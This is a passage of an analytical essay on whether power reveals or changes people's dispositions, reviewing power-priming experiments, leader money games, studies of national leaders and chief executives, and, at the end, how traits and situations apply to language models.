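Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power over someone. Others filled in a leadership questionnaire and were told they would be the manager in a later task, directing a subordinate's work with Lego bricks, evaluating it and deciding the reward. This task never took place. A baseline group did neither.

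Everyone then prepared to buy a pharmaceutical plant from another participant. Some read that the seller was one of the most competitive negotiators their sources had ever faced, and others read that the seller was one of the most cooperative. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they cared about building a relationship with the seller and how much they would trust the seller. The average of the two ratings measured their interest in a relationship.

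The table shows how much each factor changed that interest, with the other held constant. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Baseline participants | Powerful participants |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is competitive, not cooperative | −1.44 (0.53) | 0.07 (0.32) |
| Participant is proself, not prosocial | 0.46 (0.58) | −0.82 (0.32) |

Baseline participants were much less interested in a relationship with a seller who had a reputation for being competitive, and their own values did not significantly predict their interest. Among powerful participants, values did predict interest, and the seller's reputation made almost no difference. Like baseline participants, they expected the competitive seller to be more aggressive, which shows they had noticed the reputation, but they did not adjust their own plans to it.

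We would expect this pattern if power reveals dispositions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The baseline group had only about 19 people. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other do not establish that the two effects differ, and Galinsky and colleagues report no test of that difference for social values. In a rough test using their figures, the two coefficients for values differ by 1.28, with a standard error of about 0.66, which falls just short of conventional significance. The evidence on reputation is firmer, with a difference of 1.51 and a standard error of about 0.62. So the experiment shows more clearly that powerful people ignored the seller's reputation than that they followed their own values.

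The outcome was also what participants said they intended to do, since nobody negotiated. It was based on two questions, one about caring about a relationship and one about trusting the seller. The answers correlated at only 0.29, so the two questions measured largely separate things.

The managers expected to control a subordinate's reward but had no power over the seller, and those who wrote about a memory had no power over anyone in the experiment. The negotiation was as strong or weak a situation for both groups as for the baseline group, so any effect must have come from a state of mind they carried into it from another setting. For the managers, that state may have included the flattering belief that they had done well on a test of leadership.

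In other experiments in the same paper, power made people less receptive to outside influence. Fifty-two students invented names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers after seeing examples with typical endings, such as "-ium" for elements. Among students who had just completed word fragments related to power, 40 percent of the names lacked the typical endings, compared with 18 percent in the other group. In another experiment, students who had written about having power were less swayed by other people's ratings of a task. Powerful and powerless students enjoyed the task about equally when they saw no ratings.

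According to the claim about restricted variance, if power frees people from shared pressures, powerful people should also differ more from one another. In *Social power*, Brauer and Bourhis (2006) conclude from earlier research that they do, but that observers exaggerate how varied powerful groups are. Researchers therefore need to record what people do instead of relying on impressions.

### Generous and selfish uses of power

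If power reveals people's dispositions, others should benefit when it goes to someone who cares about them. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) tested this in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* by comparing communally oriented people with exchange-oriented people. Communally oriented people attend to what others need. If a colleague is ill, they cover her shift without thinking about when she will repay them. Exchange-oriented people keep track of favors and expect a fair return.

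Chen and colleagues expected communal people to associate power with responsibility and exchange-oriented people to associate it with self-interest. They brought power to mind without drawing attention to it, using words in the first study and features of the surroundings in the other two. According to Galinsky and colleagues, power made communal people more generous and exchange-oriented people more self-serving, but the two groups did not differ when they lacked power.

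The words and surroundings did not actually give participants any new freedom. As with the negotiators, the studies show that the idea of power can bring out different goals in different people, but not what either kind of person would do with control over someone's livelihood.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found a similar split with moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's self-image. In both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one were less likely to.

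This pattern goes beyond Mischel's claim. If power only removed outside pressure, people with a strong moral identity would behave as they had always wanted to, but it isn't obvious why they would have been more selfish without power. DeCelles and colleagues found a possible explanation in moral awareness, or noticing that a choice raises a moral question. Feeling powerful increased moral awareness in people with a strong moral identity and decreased it in those with a weak one. On this account, power changes something in people, but their existing dispositions determine the direction of the change.

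Because of this split, the average effect of power also depends on who receives it. Suppose people with a strong moral identity take $5 from a shared pot when they have no power and $4 when they have it, while people with a weak one take $6 and $8. If the two groups are equally common, power raises the average from $5.50 to $6, and a researcher who measured only the average would conclude that power corrupts. If four in five people have a strong moral identity, power lowers the average from $5.20 to $4.80, and the same researcher would conclude that power makes people better. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what power does to a particular person.

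### Powerful people and small cues

In 2012 Ana Guinote, Mario Weick and Alice Cai published three experiments in which powerful people followed their usual tendencies only until something suggested another response. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal they appeared in, describes the experiments in *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality*. Participants acted as managers or employees, or as advisers on university policy whose advice would either matter or be trivial.

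The first experiment was about how people judge others. Some people are quick to notice rudeness, for example, while others are quick to notice honesty. Participants played a word game and then judged people from short descriptions, such as a man who calls his friend quite smelly, which could be honest or rude. After a game with neutral words, powerful participants relied more than the others on the traits they usually noticed. After a game with words for traits they did not normally consider, they judged people by those traits instead. The game did not affect the judgments of participants with little power.

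In the second experiment, participants named charities they liked, and a week later they chose a charity to support. When the screen was blank, powerful participants were more likely than the others to pick a favorite. When the screen showed a list, powerful participants chose other charities, while people without power kept to their preferences.

The third experiment is the most relevant to the clerks and their bonus. Participants with selfish or cooperative dispositions divided valuable tokens between themselves and other people. Without any special cue, powerful participants followed their dispositions, so the selfish ones kept tokens and the cooperative ones shared them. They stopped following their dispositions after a cue to behave differently.

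Guinote argues that powerful people have to decide quickly, so they often act on whatever response comes to mind most easily. That response is usually their own habit, so power seems to magnify personality. But a word game or a list can make another response come to mind first. People with less power deliberate more, so their preferences are less extreme but steadier.

If this is right, power makes people's dispositions both more visible and less dependable. An observer who had seen a powerful person only in neutral surroundings would overestimate how consistently she will act in character. However, the publisher's summary supports only the direction of these results, because it gives no sample sizes or other figures for judging their size or precision. The word games also use the same general kind of cue as the reminders of power whose reliability is in doubt.

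The three experiments seem to contradict Galinsky and colleagues' finding that powerful participants ignored a seller's reputation and other people's opinions. Galinsky and colleagues had already noticed similar findings in Guinote's earlier work and proposed that power makes people pursue their goals. If so, powerful people would use information that suggests or serves a goal and disregard the rest.

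Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints*, suggest that powerful people follow the situation when they have no preference and resist influence when they already have one. They argue that this makes powerful people harder to influence on moral questions, because almost everyone has some immediate moral reaction. In one of their four studies, 256 students considered an ethical dilemma with no clear solution, and some of them read that everyone else had preferred the same choice. Others used different kinds of social pressure, including one that surveyed managers about pressure in their own organizations. Pitesa and Thau report that power weakened social influence across the studies, and that it did so by directing people's attention to their own thoughts and feelings.

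The token experiment is hard to explain this way, because the cue overrode participants' known preferences about sharing. The source of the influence may also matter. A manager who depends little on her colleagues can ignore their opinions, and she knows when they are trying to sway her. She can't as easily dismiss a thought that a word game has prompted without her noticing. This difference would explain both sets of results, but it is an explanation after the fact. To test it, researchers could give powerful people the same suggestion twice, once as a colleague's opinion and once as a hidden cue.

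### Leaders who divide real money

Recalling memories or playing word games does not change how much control people actually have over others. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave participants real control by letting them decide how much money other people in the room would receive. They varied leaders' power by changing how many followers they had and how many options they could choose from.

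In the first study, 162 of 478 business students were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four payout options, in points worth money. The default gave the leader 220 points and each follower 190, and the other options changed those amounts.

| Option | Change for the leader | Total change for the followers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Prosocial | −10 | +20 for each follower |
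| Antisocial | +50 | −60 |
| Very antisocial (only with four options) | +150 | −180 |

Leaders saw only one of the four labels, "default". Under both antisocial options, the followers lost 6 points for every 5 that the leader gained, so choosing either one reduced the group's total.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same payoffs, in euros, with 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*). The table shows the share of leaders in each study who chose an antisocial option. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are predictions from their statistical model, and those for Giurge and colleagues come from the raw counts.

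| | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders in both studies were more selfish when they had four options. Having more followers made them considerably more selfish in the first study but not in the second.

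Both manipulations changed more than power. When a leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders with three followers may have felt they were doing less harm to each person. They could have kept each follower's loss the same, but they would then have had to pay the leader more to preserve the ratio of gains to losses, and could not have separated the effect of extra followers from the effect of extra money.

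The fourth option is a problem because it is the most selfish one. In Giurge and colleagues' data, 25 percent of leaders with three options chose the ordinary antisocial option, compared with 29 percent of leaders with four. Another 22 percent of leaders with four options chose the very antisocial one, which the others did not have. The extra option also drew people away from the default and prosocial choices, so it did more than let already selfish leaders take more, but that shift can happen without any change in the leader.

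Bendahan and colleagues describe the leader's decision with a formula that helps to show why. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a choice to the leader is

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting payment, *x* is how far the choice favors the leader, and *l* is what the leader earns for each unit of *x*. The social norm allows choices up to *n*, and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort the leader feels for each unit beyond *n*. Bendahan and colleagues express the hypothesis that power changes people by assuming that this discomfort falls as power, *p*, rises.

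A leader breaks the norm only if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). If each unit earns 1 point and causes discomfort worth 1.2, she stays within the norm. If power reduces the discomfort to 0.8, she takes as much as the rules allow. In this model, a leader who resists a smaller gain also resists a larger one, because discomfort grows in proportion to the gain. Leaders who turn selfish when the fourth option appears must therefore have changed.

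But a leader's discomfort at breaking the norm may not depend on how much she takes. Suppose breaking it always feels as bad to her as losing 100 points. She would then refuse to break it for 50 points but agree for 150, even though her conscience is the same in both cases. The experiments do not show which description of discomfort is right, so the larger share of selfish choices could reflect either weaker scruples or a bigger temptation.

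### Honest leaders with growing power

In a second study, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders over time. They measured personality, including honesty, several weeks before the experiment. On the day of the experiment, they asked participants which option a responsible leader should choose and announced the results. Only about 3 percent had named the antisocial option.

The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All the leaders began with one follower and three options, and 96 kept the same number of each throughout. The other 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third. Payments averaged about $59, which is substantial for an experiment.

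Most leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option. Among them, 47 percent of those with less power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 percent among leaders who gained power, but stayed between 13 and 15 percent among those with less power. Most of the increase came in the last stage, when the most lucrative option appeared. The smaller increase after the leaders gained followers was not quite significant.

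Citing Mischel's idea of weak situations, Bendahan and colleagues expected power to corrupt dishonest leaders more than honest ones. Honesty predicted fewer selfish choices at the start, but it did not significantly change how much selfishness grew with power. They concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption.

The study compared leaders who had a lot of power with leaders who already had some, so it is not a good test of the hypothesis that power reveals dispositions. Even leaders with one follower could choose any of the available options for paying themselves, and nobody could object or punish them. The situation was therefore weak for all the leaders, and honesty predicted behavior in it, as Mischel would expect. A better test of his claim would include leaders whose followers could reject an unfair division.

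Honest leaders would also remain less selfish than dishonest ones if power increased selfish choices equally in both groups. For example, if an honest leader goes from one selfish choice to three and a dishonest leader goes from two to four, the honest leader's selfish choices have risen just as much, but she is still the better leader. Only 72 leaders in the study gained power, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how fast honest and dishonest leaders changed.

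Power increased selfish choices more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone (coefficients of 1.91 and 0.81). Bendahan and colleagues measured the hormone in saliva before the experiment and did not manipulate it, so the difference could be due to something related to testosterone rather than the hormone itself.

Mead and colleagues (2018) followed up this result by testing whether gaining power changes people's scores on narcissism, particularly the part that involves feeling entitled and exploiting others. They expected the largest change in people with high testosterone. In *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, Dolan (2018) reports that higher testosterone was linked to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Measuring a trait after people gain power detects a change in disposition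 better than counting selfish choices does, though a higher score on the same day may reflect only a passing mood.

Giurge and colleagues also gave leaders a questionnaire about moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose. Leaders answered it after reading their options but before choosing. The score was the percentage of importance they gave to general principles, as opposed to personal gain, approval or existing rules. Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points, or roughly half a standard deviation, lower than leaders with one.

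Leaders with more followers showed weaker moral principles when they reasoned about the dilemmas. This is some of the better evidence in these experiments that power changes how people think, because neither the size of the prize nor the harm to each follower was at stake in the dilemmas. Yet these leaders did not behave more selfishly. Leaders with more options did, but their moral reasoning was no different. If power corrupts by weakening people's principles, the same leaders should have shown both effects.

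The result for options is fragile too. Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that the leaders might have been able to identify their followers. When they put these leaders back, the effect of having more options was no longer significant. They suggest that leaders may hold back when they can identify the people they would be taking money from. That would fit the theory, since an identifiable follower exerts some social pressure, but 14 leaders are too few to establish this explanation.

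### Remembering power and having it

Much of the research on power relies on priming, in which researchers activate an idea and look for effects on later behavior. In the most common method, participants write a short essay about a time they had power over someone. This is cheap and works online, but other researchers who have used it haven't always found the expected effects.

In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell ran three preregistered studies to test whether people who feel powerful worry less about their reputation. The question matters to the theory of situational strength because fear of a bad reputation is one of the ordinary pressures that restrain behavior. The first two studies used priming, one with an essay and the other with power-related words, but neither made people feel significantly more powerful. A modified essay did so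 in the third study, but the researchers still found no evidence that people cared less about their reputation.

FORRT's replication database entry *From Power to Inaction* records one failed attempt to repeat a study of power and ambivalence. A single failure is weak evidence about the whole literature, but together with Imada and colleagues' results it is a reason to be cautious about small priming studies, including most of those that support the idea that power reveals dispositions.

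In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the essay by arguing that it works only for people who easily remember having had power. Someone who struggles to think of an example may conclude that she isn't powerful, and feel less powerful than before. If some groups of participants find the task harder than others do, the same experiment could succeed in one place and fail in another.

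Lammers and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with between 97 and 202 participants. In the first, remembering power instead of powerlessness raised confidence by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among people who found it easy to remember, and had practically no effect among those who found it hard. The pattern was the same in the next two, which concerned disobeying a landlord who wanted a tenant to move out and breaking the speed limit when late for an appointment.

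The explanation is reasonable, but across all participants the essay had no significant effect on either disobedience or speeding. Without the question about ease, both experiments would have appeared to fail.

Participants in these three experiments also didn't rate how easy it had been to remember until they had answered the other questions, so some might have said it was easy because they had just described themselves as confident. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by asking for either two memories or eight. But writing eight takes longer and is more tedious, and that group ended up with 86 people, compared with 116 in the other. Some people may have given up on the longer task, in which case those who stayed were no longer a random sample.

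As with affordances, this explanation is convincing only if researchers measure ease each time and predict beforehand where the effect will appear.

Giving people real control over payoffs provides better evidence than asking them to remember or imagine having power, for a reason more basic than replication. Someone who writes about having been a manager is still under the same constraints as every other participant. Her situation has not become weaker, so the essay tests the effect of thinking about power, not what people do when nobody can stop them. Bendahan and colleagues also point out that memory tasks and imagined roles can reveal what the study is about, and participants may then act the way they think powerful people act. In their money games, leaders saw only their own options and never learned that others had fewer. A separate group of 90 people rated the leaders with more followers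 and options as more powerful, so the researchers did not have to reveal the study's purpose by asking the leaders themselves.

Without the priming studies, there is much less evidence that power reveals dispositions. Some comes from the negotiators who expected to be managers, but Galinsky and colleagues combined their results with those of the essay writers when comparing values with reputation. DeCelles and colleagues' survey of adults provides more, though people who see themselves as moral may also describe their own conduct favorably. In Bendahan and colleagues' study, leaders' honesty predicted their first decisions but not how they responded to more power.

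The money games have their own limits. The first study took about 15 minutes, and the leaders could not use their power to gain more of it or to keep anyone from taking it away. They also knew that the experimenters had written every option on the sheet, so choosing even the worst one broke no rule. Bendahan and colleagues note that most real leaders consider the chance of getting caught before they abuse their position. The leaders in the games did not have to consider this, which makes their situation weak in the way the theory requires. But they held power too briefly to show what years of it would do to them.

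## National leaders and chief executives with few constraints

National leaders can hold power for decades, unlike the leaders in the money games, who held it for minutes. In some countries, no parliament, court or free press can stop them. If dispositions show in weak situations, who governs a country should matter more when that person faces fewer constraints.

The historian Thomas Carlyle thought great men made history, while Leo Tolstoy thought they only gave their names to events they did not control. The sociologist Max Weber thought individual leaders can matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy and custom do not constrain them, a position close to Mischel's.

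### Deaths in office

Comparing a country's growth under two leaders isn't enough to test these views, because the economy also affects who governs. Voters often remove governments in recessions, and coups are rarer when growth is high. If growth recovers under a new president, the recession may have brought him to power and then ended on its own.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may be responses to events in the country. One of their cases is Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986. Growth averaged −7.7 percent a year during his 11 years in power and 2.4 percent a year afterward.

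Across 130 countries, 77 leaders died in this way between 1945 and 2000, and 57 of those deaths had good enough growth data to study. For each of the 57, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

If leaders matter, growth should change more than usual, in either direction, when one dies. The study tested for this rather than for an average rise or fall, because the death of a bad leader should raise growth and the death of a good one should lower it, so the changes could cancel out. The average change was in fact close to zero.

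Suppose that growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, and that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds θ percentage points a year. The difference between two averages over *T* years then has a variance of 2σ²/*T* from chance alone. A change of leader adds 2θ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of the successor. Dividing the total by the part due to chance gives

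*J* = 1 + *T*θ²(1 − ρ) / σ²

If leaders make no difference, *J* is 1. Jones and Olken found 1.31, so the variance was 31 percent larger than chance would produce. If *T* is 5, σ is about 6 points and successors' quality is unrelated to their predecessors', θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, a country with the better leader would be about 16 percent richer than under an average one. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

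The result based on *J* is just short of conventional significance (p = 0.057), but a second test, which compares each change with other periods in the same country, gives stronger evidence (p = 0.017). Growth did not predict leaders' deaths, which supports the assumption that their timing was random.

### Autocracies and democracies

Jones and Olken then divided the deaths by the country's political institutions in the year before.

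| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths | 29 | 22 |
| *J* | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Effect of a leader one standard deviation better | 2.1 points a year | None detected |

Among autocrats, the effect was clear in the nine cases without political parties and undetectable in the 15 with them. Nine deaths are a very small sample, but the pattern fits the theory, since even a ruling party can obstruct a ruler. Inflation also changed unusually after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did, which is plausible because an autocrat can often tell the central bank what to do.

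In the poorest countries, however, even the deaths of autocrats had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken suggest that weak states may limit what a ruler can achieve. If no one carries out a president's orders outside the capital, the president may have little influence on the economy even without organized opposition. A leader's disposition can affect a country only if the leader has the means to act as well as freedom from restraint.

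The difference between the two kinds of regime is less certain than it looks in the table. If leaders mattered equally in both, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise by chance about one time in eight, according to a rough test using the two values of *J*.

Berry and Fowler (2021) also warn in *Leadership or luck?* that a sudden death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over, and that this disruption could be mistaken for the effect of a new leader. Jones and Olken still find their result for autocrats when they also leave out the first two years after the death, so brief turmoil is unlikely to explain it.

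Berry and Fowler used a method that does not depend on leaders' deaths. They measured how much of the variation in economic growth a country's leaders seemed to explain, then shuffled the order of the leaders and measured it again. Each leader's term stayed the same length but moved to a different time, so apart from any remaining real leader effects, the shuffled terms could seem to explain growth only because of chance or economic trends. The real order explained growth better than 997 of 1,000 shuffled ones. The estimated effect of a leader one standard deviation above average was again about 1.5 points a year.

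Berry and Fowler found that leaders accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in growth in countries that were always autocracies (p = 0.053) and 26 percent in countries that had changed regime (p = 0.006). They found no effect in countries that were always democracies. Their data overlap with Jones and Olken's, so the confirmation is only partly independent, but it is reassuring that two such different methods agree.

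Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, could identify only about 45 of 650 leaders as good or bad for growth. In simulations where they knew each leader's true contribution, estimating it from average growth during the leader's time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.5 points when they assumed that all leaders were equally good. Strong growth under a particular ruler may therefore be due to luck.

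Their findings about regimes have also changed. In an earlier version, *Shrinking dictators*, leader effects varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. In the 2020 version they varied more in autocracies, but growth there was so erratic that individual autocrats were no more likely to stand out than democratic leaders. Studies also commonly find that growth is less volatile in democracies, as Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) summarizes. Constraints on leaders could explain some of that stability, but democracies may also have fewer shocks unrelated to leaders.

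The evidence that leaders affect growth in autocracies is fairly good. Leaders probably matter less in democracies, but estimates of the difference depend heavily on the method. These studies also don't measure personality, and leaders differ in education, allies and beliefs about economics, any of which could affect growth.

### Chief executives and their discretion

In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein addressed a similar dispute about companies. Some researchers thought that executives' choices determine how well a firm performs, and others thought that markets and inertia leave executives little to decide. Hambrick and Finkelstein argued that executives' influence depends on their managerial discretion, meaning how much latitude they have. An executive's character should therefore affect what the company does mainly when discretion is high.

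They identified three sources of discretion. The first is the industry. The head of a software company can change products, prices and markets, while the head of a gas utility may need a regulator's approval to raise prices. The second is the company, because an old firm with expensive factories is hard to redirect, and a powerful board can block the attempt. The third is the executive, since a well-connected person who tolerates uncertainty will see more options and can carry out more of them.

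Including the executive is sensible in practice but makes Mischel's theory harder to test, because it puts part of the person into the measure of the situation. If a bold executive changes more than a timid one in the same job, we could say either that personality mattered or that the bold one had more discretion. Comparing industries or countries avoids this problem.

In 1990, Finkelstein and Hambrick compared 100 organizations in the computer, chemical and natural gas distribution industries. Top managers who had worked together for a long time tended to keep the same strategy and stay close to industry norms. This link was strongest where managers had the most discretion. In 2007, Craig Crossland and Hambrick compared large firms in the United States, Germany and Japan. Chief executives seemed to account for more of the variation in performance in the United States, where national norms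 and the way companies are owned and governed restrict executives less.

Both results fit the theory, but studies that estimate how much chief executives contribute to performance can mistake chance for their influence. *How much do leaders matter?*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, cites a 2010 estimate that chief executives explain 14 percent of a company's profitability. It also cites a survey in which chief executives credited themselves with 30 percent of their firm's performance and directors credited them with 40 percent.

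Suppose a firm's profits are pure noise, and *k* executives run it in succession over *n* years. Average profits under each will still differ, and those differences will on average seem to explain (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variance. With three executives in 15 years, that is 2/14, or about 14 percent. A percentage of that size therefore means little until we know how much chance alone would produce, though this doesn't mean the 2010 estimate was all chance.

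Actual profits also rise and fall over long periods, which makes the problem worse because an executive who happens to serve during an upswing gets credit for it. Berry and Fowler's shuffling accounts for both problems. When they applied it to almost 600 large American companies, the real sequence of chief executives explained 13.6 percent of the variation in return on assets, while shuffled sequences explained an average of 14.7 percent. Of nine measures, only cash holdings showed a significant effect.

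This is a serious objection to many earlier estimates, but it does not settle whether executives matter more when they have more discretion, because Berry and Fowler analyzed all the companies together. An effect confined to a few industries could disappear in the average. Their test also cannot reliably detect effects as small as 5 percent, or effects that appear only after an executive has left. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that chance accounts for much of the estimated effect of executives, and Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a better statistical method puts the effect well above chance.

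How much leaders matter depends on more than their discretion. Coaches accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in wins in American professional football, and for even more in basketball, although teams can fire them at any time. In football, a season with one standard deviation more wins makes a coach 13 percentage points less likely to be replaced. Teams clearly want to win, but coaches have a good deal of freedom in how to do it. Strong pressure toward a goal can leave differences in skill fully visible, as in an examination hall. A leader effect can therefore reflect leaders' ability as well as their inclinations.

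### Would someone else have done the same?

In the late 1960s the political scientist Fred Greenstein pointed out that people often confuse whether a leader's acts changed the outcome with whether another person in the same position would have acted differently. A railway signaller who stops a train before a broken bridge saves every passenger, but any other signaller who knew about the bridge would have done the same, so we can learn almost nothing about her character from what she did.

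Mao Zedong ruled China from 1949 until he died in 1976. According to Jones and Olken, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterward. Over 20 years, growth of 1.7 percent a year raises people's incomes by about 40 percent, while 5.9 percent more than triples them.

In 1958, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into huge communes and took workers away from the fields to make steel. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

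Another Communist leader might not have avoided all of this. Stalin had already collectivized Soviet farms, and most of Mao's senior colleagues supported the Great Leap at first. Mao's disposition mattered more in 1959, when his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign. Mao removed Peng and renewed the campaign. A leader more willing to hear bad news might have ended it sooner. The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, depended on Mao even more. He turned students against much of his own party's leadership. The main targets were Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, who had helped the economy recover from the famine, and it is hard to imagine either of them starting such a campaign in Mao's place.

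What would have happened without Mao also depends on who would have replaced him. Edward Glaeser and colleagues, whom Easterly and Pennings quote, wrote that "there was nothing pre-destined about Deng" succeeding him. Mao's widow and her radical allies were contenders until their rivals arrested them a month after his death, and growth would probably have been slower if they had won. Comparing Mao with Deng may therefore exaggerate how unusual Mao was. It also credits Deng with some advantages he did not create, including a population ready for change and a poor economy with plenty of room to catch up.

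### Who reaches the top

Jones and Olken's formula fixes the spread of quality among leaders at 1. If we let it vary and call it σ<sub>l</sub>, the part of *J* due to leaders depends on θσ<sub>l</sub>, the effect of quality multiplied by its spread. For autocrats, that product is about 2.1 points of growth, which could come from an effect of 2.1 and a spread of 1, or an effect of 1.05 and a spread of 2. If the spread is 1, autocrats matter more because they are less constrained, but if it is 2, they matter more partly because they differ more from one another.

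The growth data can't separate these possibilities. Jones and Olken acknowledge that autocracies also choose and remove their leaders differently. Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may select good leaders more consistently, so it makes little difference which candidate wins. Boards could do the same when they hire chief executives. A study would then find no leader effect, even though replacing the chosen leader with a random member of the public could be disastrous.

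People who reach positions with few constraints are not a random sample of the population. An officer who takes power in a coup has to want it enough to risk his life and probably other people's. Jones and Olken found some signs that leaders who had seized power affected growth more than other autocrats did, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 13 deaths.

A ruler's disposition affects the country more when the ruler faces few constraints, while selection influences which dispositions rulers have. The effects of weak constraints and selection can be hard to tell apart because, as with workers in selective jobs, a trait that all rulers share can't explain differences between them, even if it shapes how each of them governs. We can therefore learn little from studies of leader effects about what an ordinary citizen would do with the same power.

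Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found that when autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the shortfall is concentrated in personalist regimes, where one person holds power rather than a party or other institution. Autocracies with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. However, the shortfall appears with only some measures of personalism, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

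Mischel's theory predicts that unchecked rulers will differ more from one another, but it doesn't predict that they will be worse on average. The lower average could come from the kind of people who win personal power, what holding power does to them, or what they have to do to keep it.

### The pressures that remain

Even an autocrat without a parliament or free press has people to fear. Jones and Olken counted 1,184 departures from office, in which 222 leaders were deposed and 28 were assassinated. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and coups removed about two-thirds of them. The main threat usually comes from the officers and officials a ruler depends on.

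Autocrats lose power less often than democratic leaders. In Berry and Fowler's data, about 5.5 percent of leaders in lasting autocracies left office each year, compared with 27 percent in lasting democracies. But a deposed dictator may face exile, prison or death, while a democratic leader who loses an election can usually return to private life. In Meyer, Dalal and Hermida's terms, constraints on the dictator are weak, but the consequences of a mistake can be severe.

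Those consequences don't necessarily push a ruler toward governing well. Economic growth one standard deviation higher lowered the yearly chance of a change of leader by 0.6 percentage points in autocracies, compared with 2.7 in democracies. The reduction was about a tenth of the usual rate in both, but an autocrat still has less to fear from a year of poor growth than a democratic leader does. An unpaid army is a greater danger to him, so a president who depends on a few hundred officers may give them import licenses and government contracts while schools go without teachers. A generous person in his position might do the same to stay alive. His situation is weak in relation to ordinary citizens but strong in relation to the people who could overthrow him.

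Some of what looks like a ruler's character may therefore be a response to danger, though rulers also differ in how they respond. Many historians think that Mao started the Cultural Revolution partly because he feared that his colleagues would push him aside, or denounce him after his death as Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. Another leader with the same fears might have bargained with his rivals or retired. Mao purged his rivals, which left fewer people who could restrain him. A ruler can make his own situation weaker by defeating his rivals, which the leaders in the money games could not do.

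## Language models under detailed instructions and when left to choose

Researchers can put several language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same situation, run each one a hundred times, and then change a single sentence of the instructions. Nobody can do this with historical events, for example by rerunning 1966 in China with someone else in Mao's place. To apply Mischel's theory to the results of such experiments, we first have to decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a situation for a program that produces text.

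### What counts as a trait or a situation

A developer trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then trains it further to behave in certain ways, such as answering helpfully and refusing dangerous requests. Models trained differently can behave differently in the same situation. A single model's behavior can also vary with its persona, the character someone instructs it to play. Even with the same persona and request, its behavior can change from run to run, because most systems choose each word partly at random.

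Only the differences between models resemble differences between people, because training gives each model tendencies that carry over from one conversation to the next. A persona lasts only as long as the instruction that sets it. Differences between runs are like differences in one person's behavior from day to day, and they can be considerable. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the steps that models took when they repeated identical tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. An observer who saw only one run of each model could easily mistake random variation for a lasting difference between the models.

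Models give stable answers to some questionnaires. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models from six companies whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model's answers varied little over ten repetitions. The models also differed less from one another than people do, and a narrow spread of a trait lowers its correlation with behavior, as Rohrer and Arslan's formula shows. Having few models also makes a correlation harder to detect. With 11 models, as with the 11 Stanford guards, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and models that learned from much the same text are not fully independent cases.

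A model may give stable answers to a questionnaire and still behave inconsistently. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many tests of models' morals assume that models have lasting values or character traits. Situationists challenge the same assumption about people.

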